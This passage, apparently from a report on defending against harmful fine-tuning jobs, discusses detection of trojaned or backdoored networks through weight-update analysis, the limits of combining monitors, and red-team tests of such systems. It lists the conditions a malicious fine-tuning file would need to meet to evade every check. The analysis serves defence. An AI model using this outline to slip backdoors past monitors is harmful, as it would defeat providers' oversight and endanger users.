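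Another option is to compare each job with known harmless ones. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) measures how a network's internal signals normally change during fine-tuning and flags updates that deviate. This method reliably distinguished harmful updates from harmless ones across four datasets and eight attacks. Providers run enough jobs to build such a reference, but they would need to keep it up to date. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting hidden triggers, warns that weight-based methods need careful calibration for each architecture and that attackers adapt as detectors improve.

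#### Combining different checks

An attacker will look for a job that all the monitors miss, so their misses can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, three monitors that each missed 30% of harmful jobs would together miss only 2.7%.

Combining checks is more useful if they fail for different reasons. To evade the combination, a file would have to look innocent to a careful reader, leave the probe losses unaffected, produce no unusual change in the weights and yield a model that passes tests based on the file's contents. The provider could also run an activation probe on requests after release. Any of these checks could plausibly fail, but a file that defeats one may be easier to catch with another.

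More checks also produce more false alarms. Three monitors that each flag 2% of harmless jobs could together flag almost 6%. To test the combination, the provider could give a team full knowledge of the monitors and a fixed budget, then count how many harmful jobs the team gets past them. None of the fine-tuning studies described above reports such a test on a combined system.
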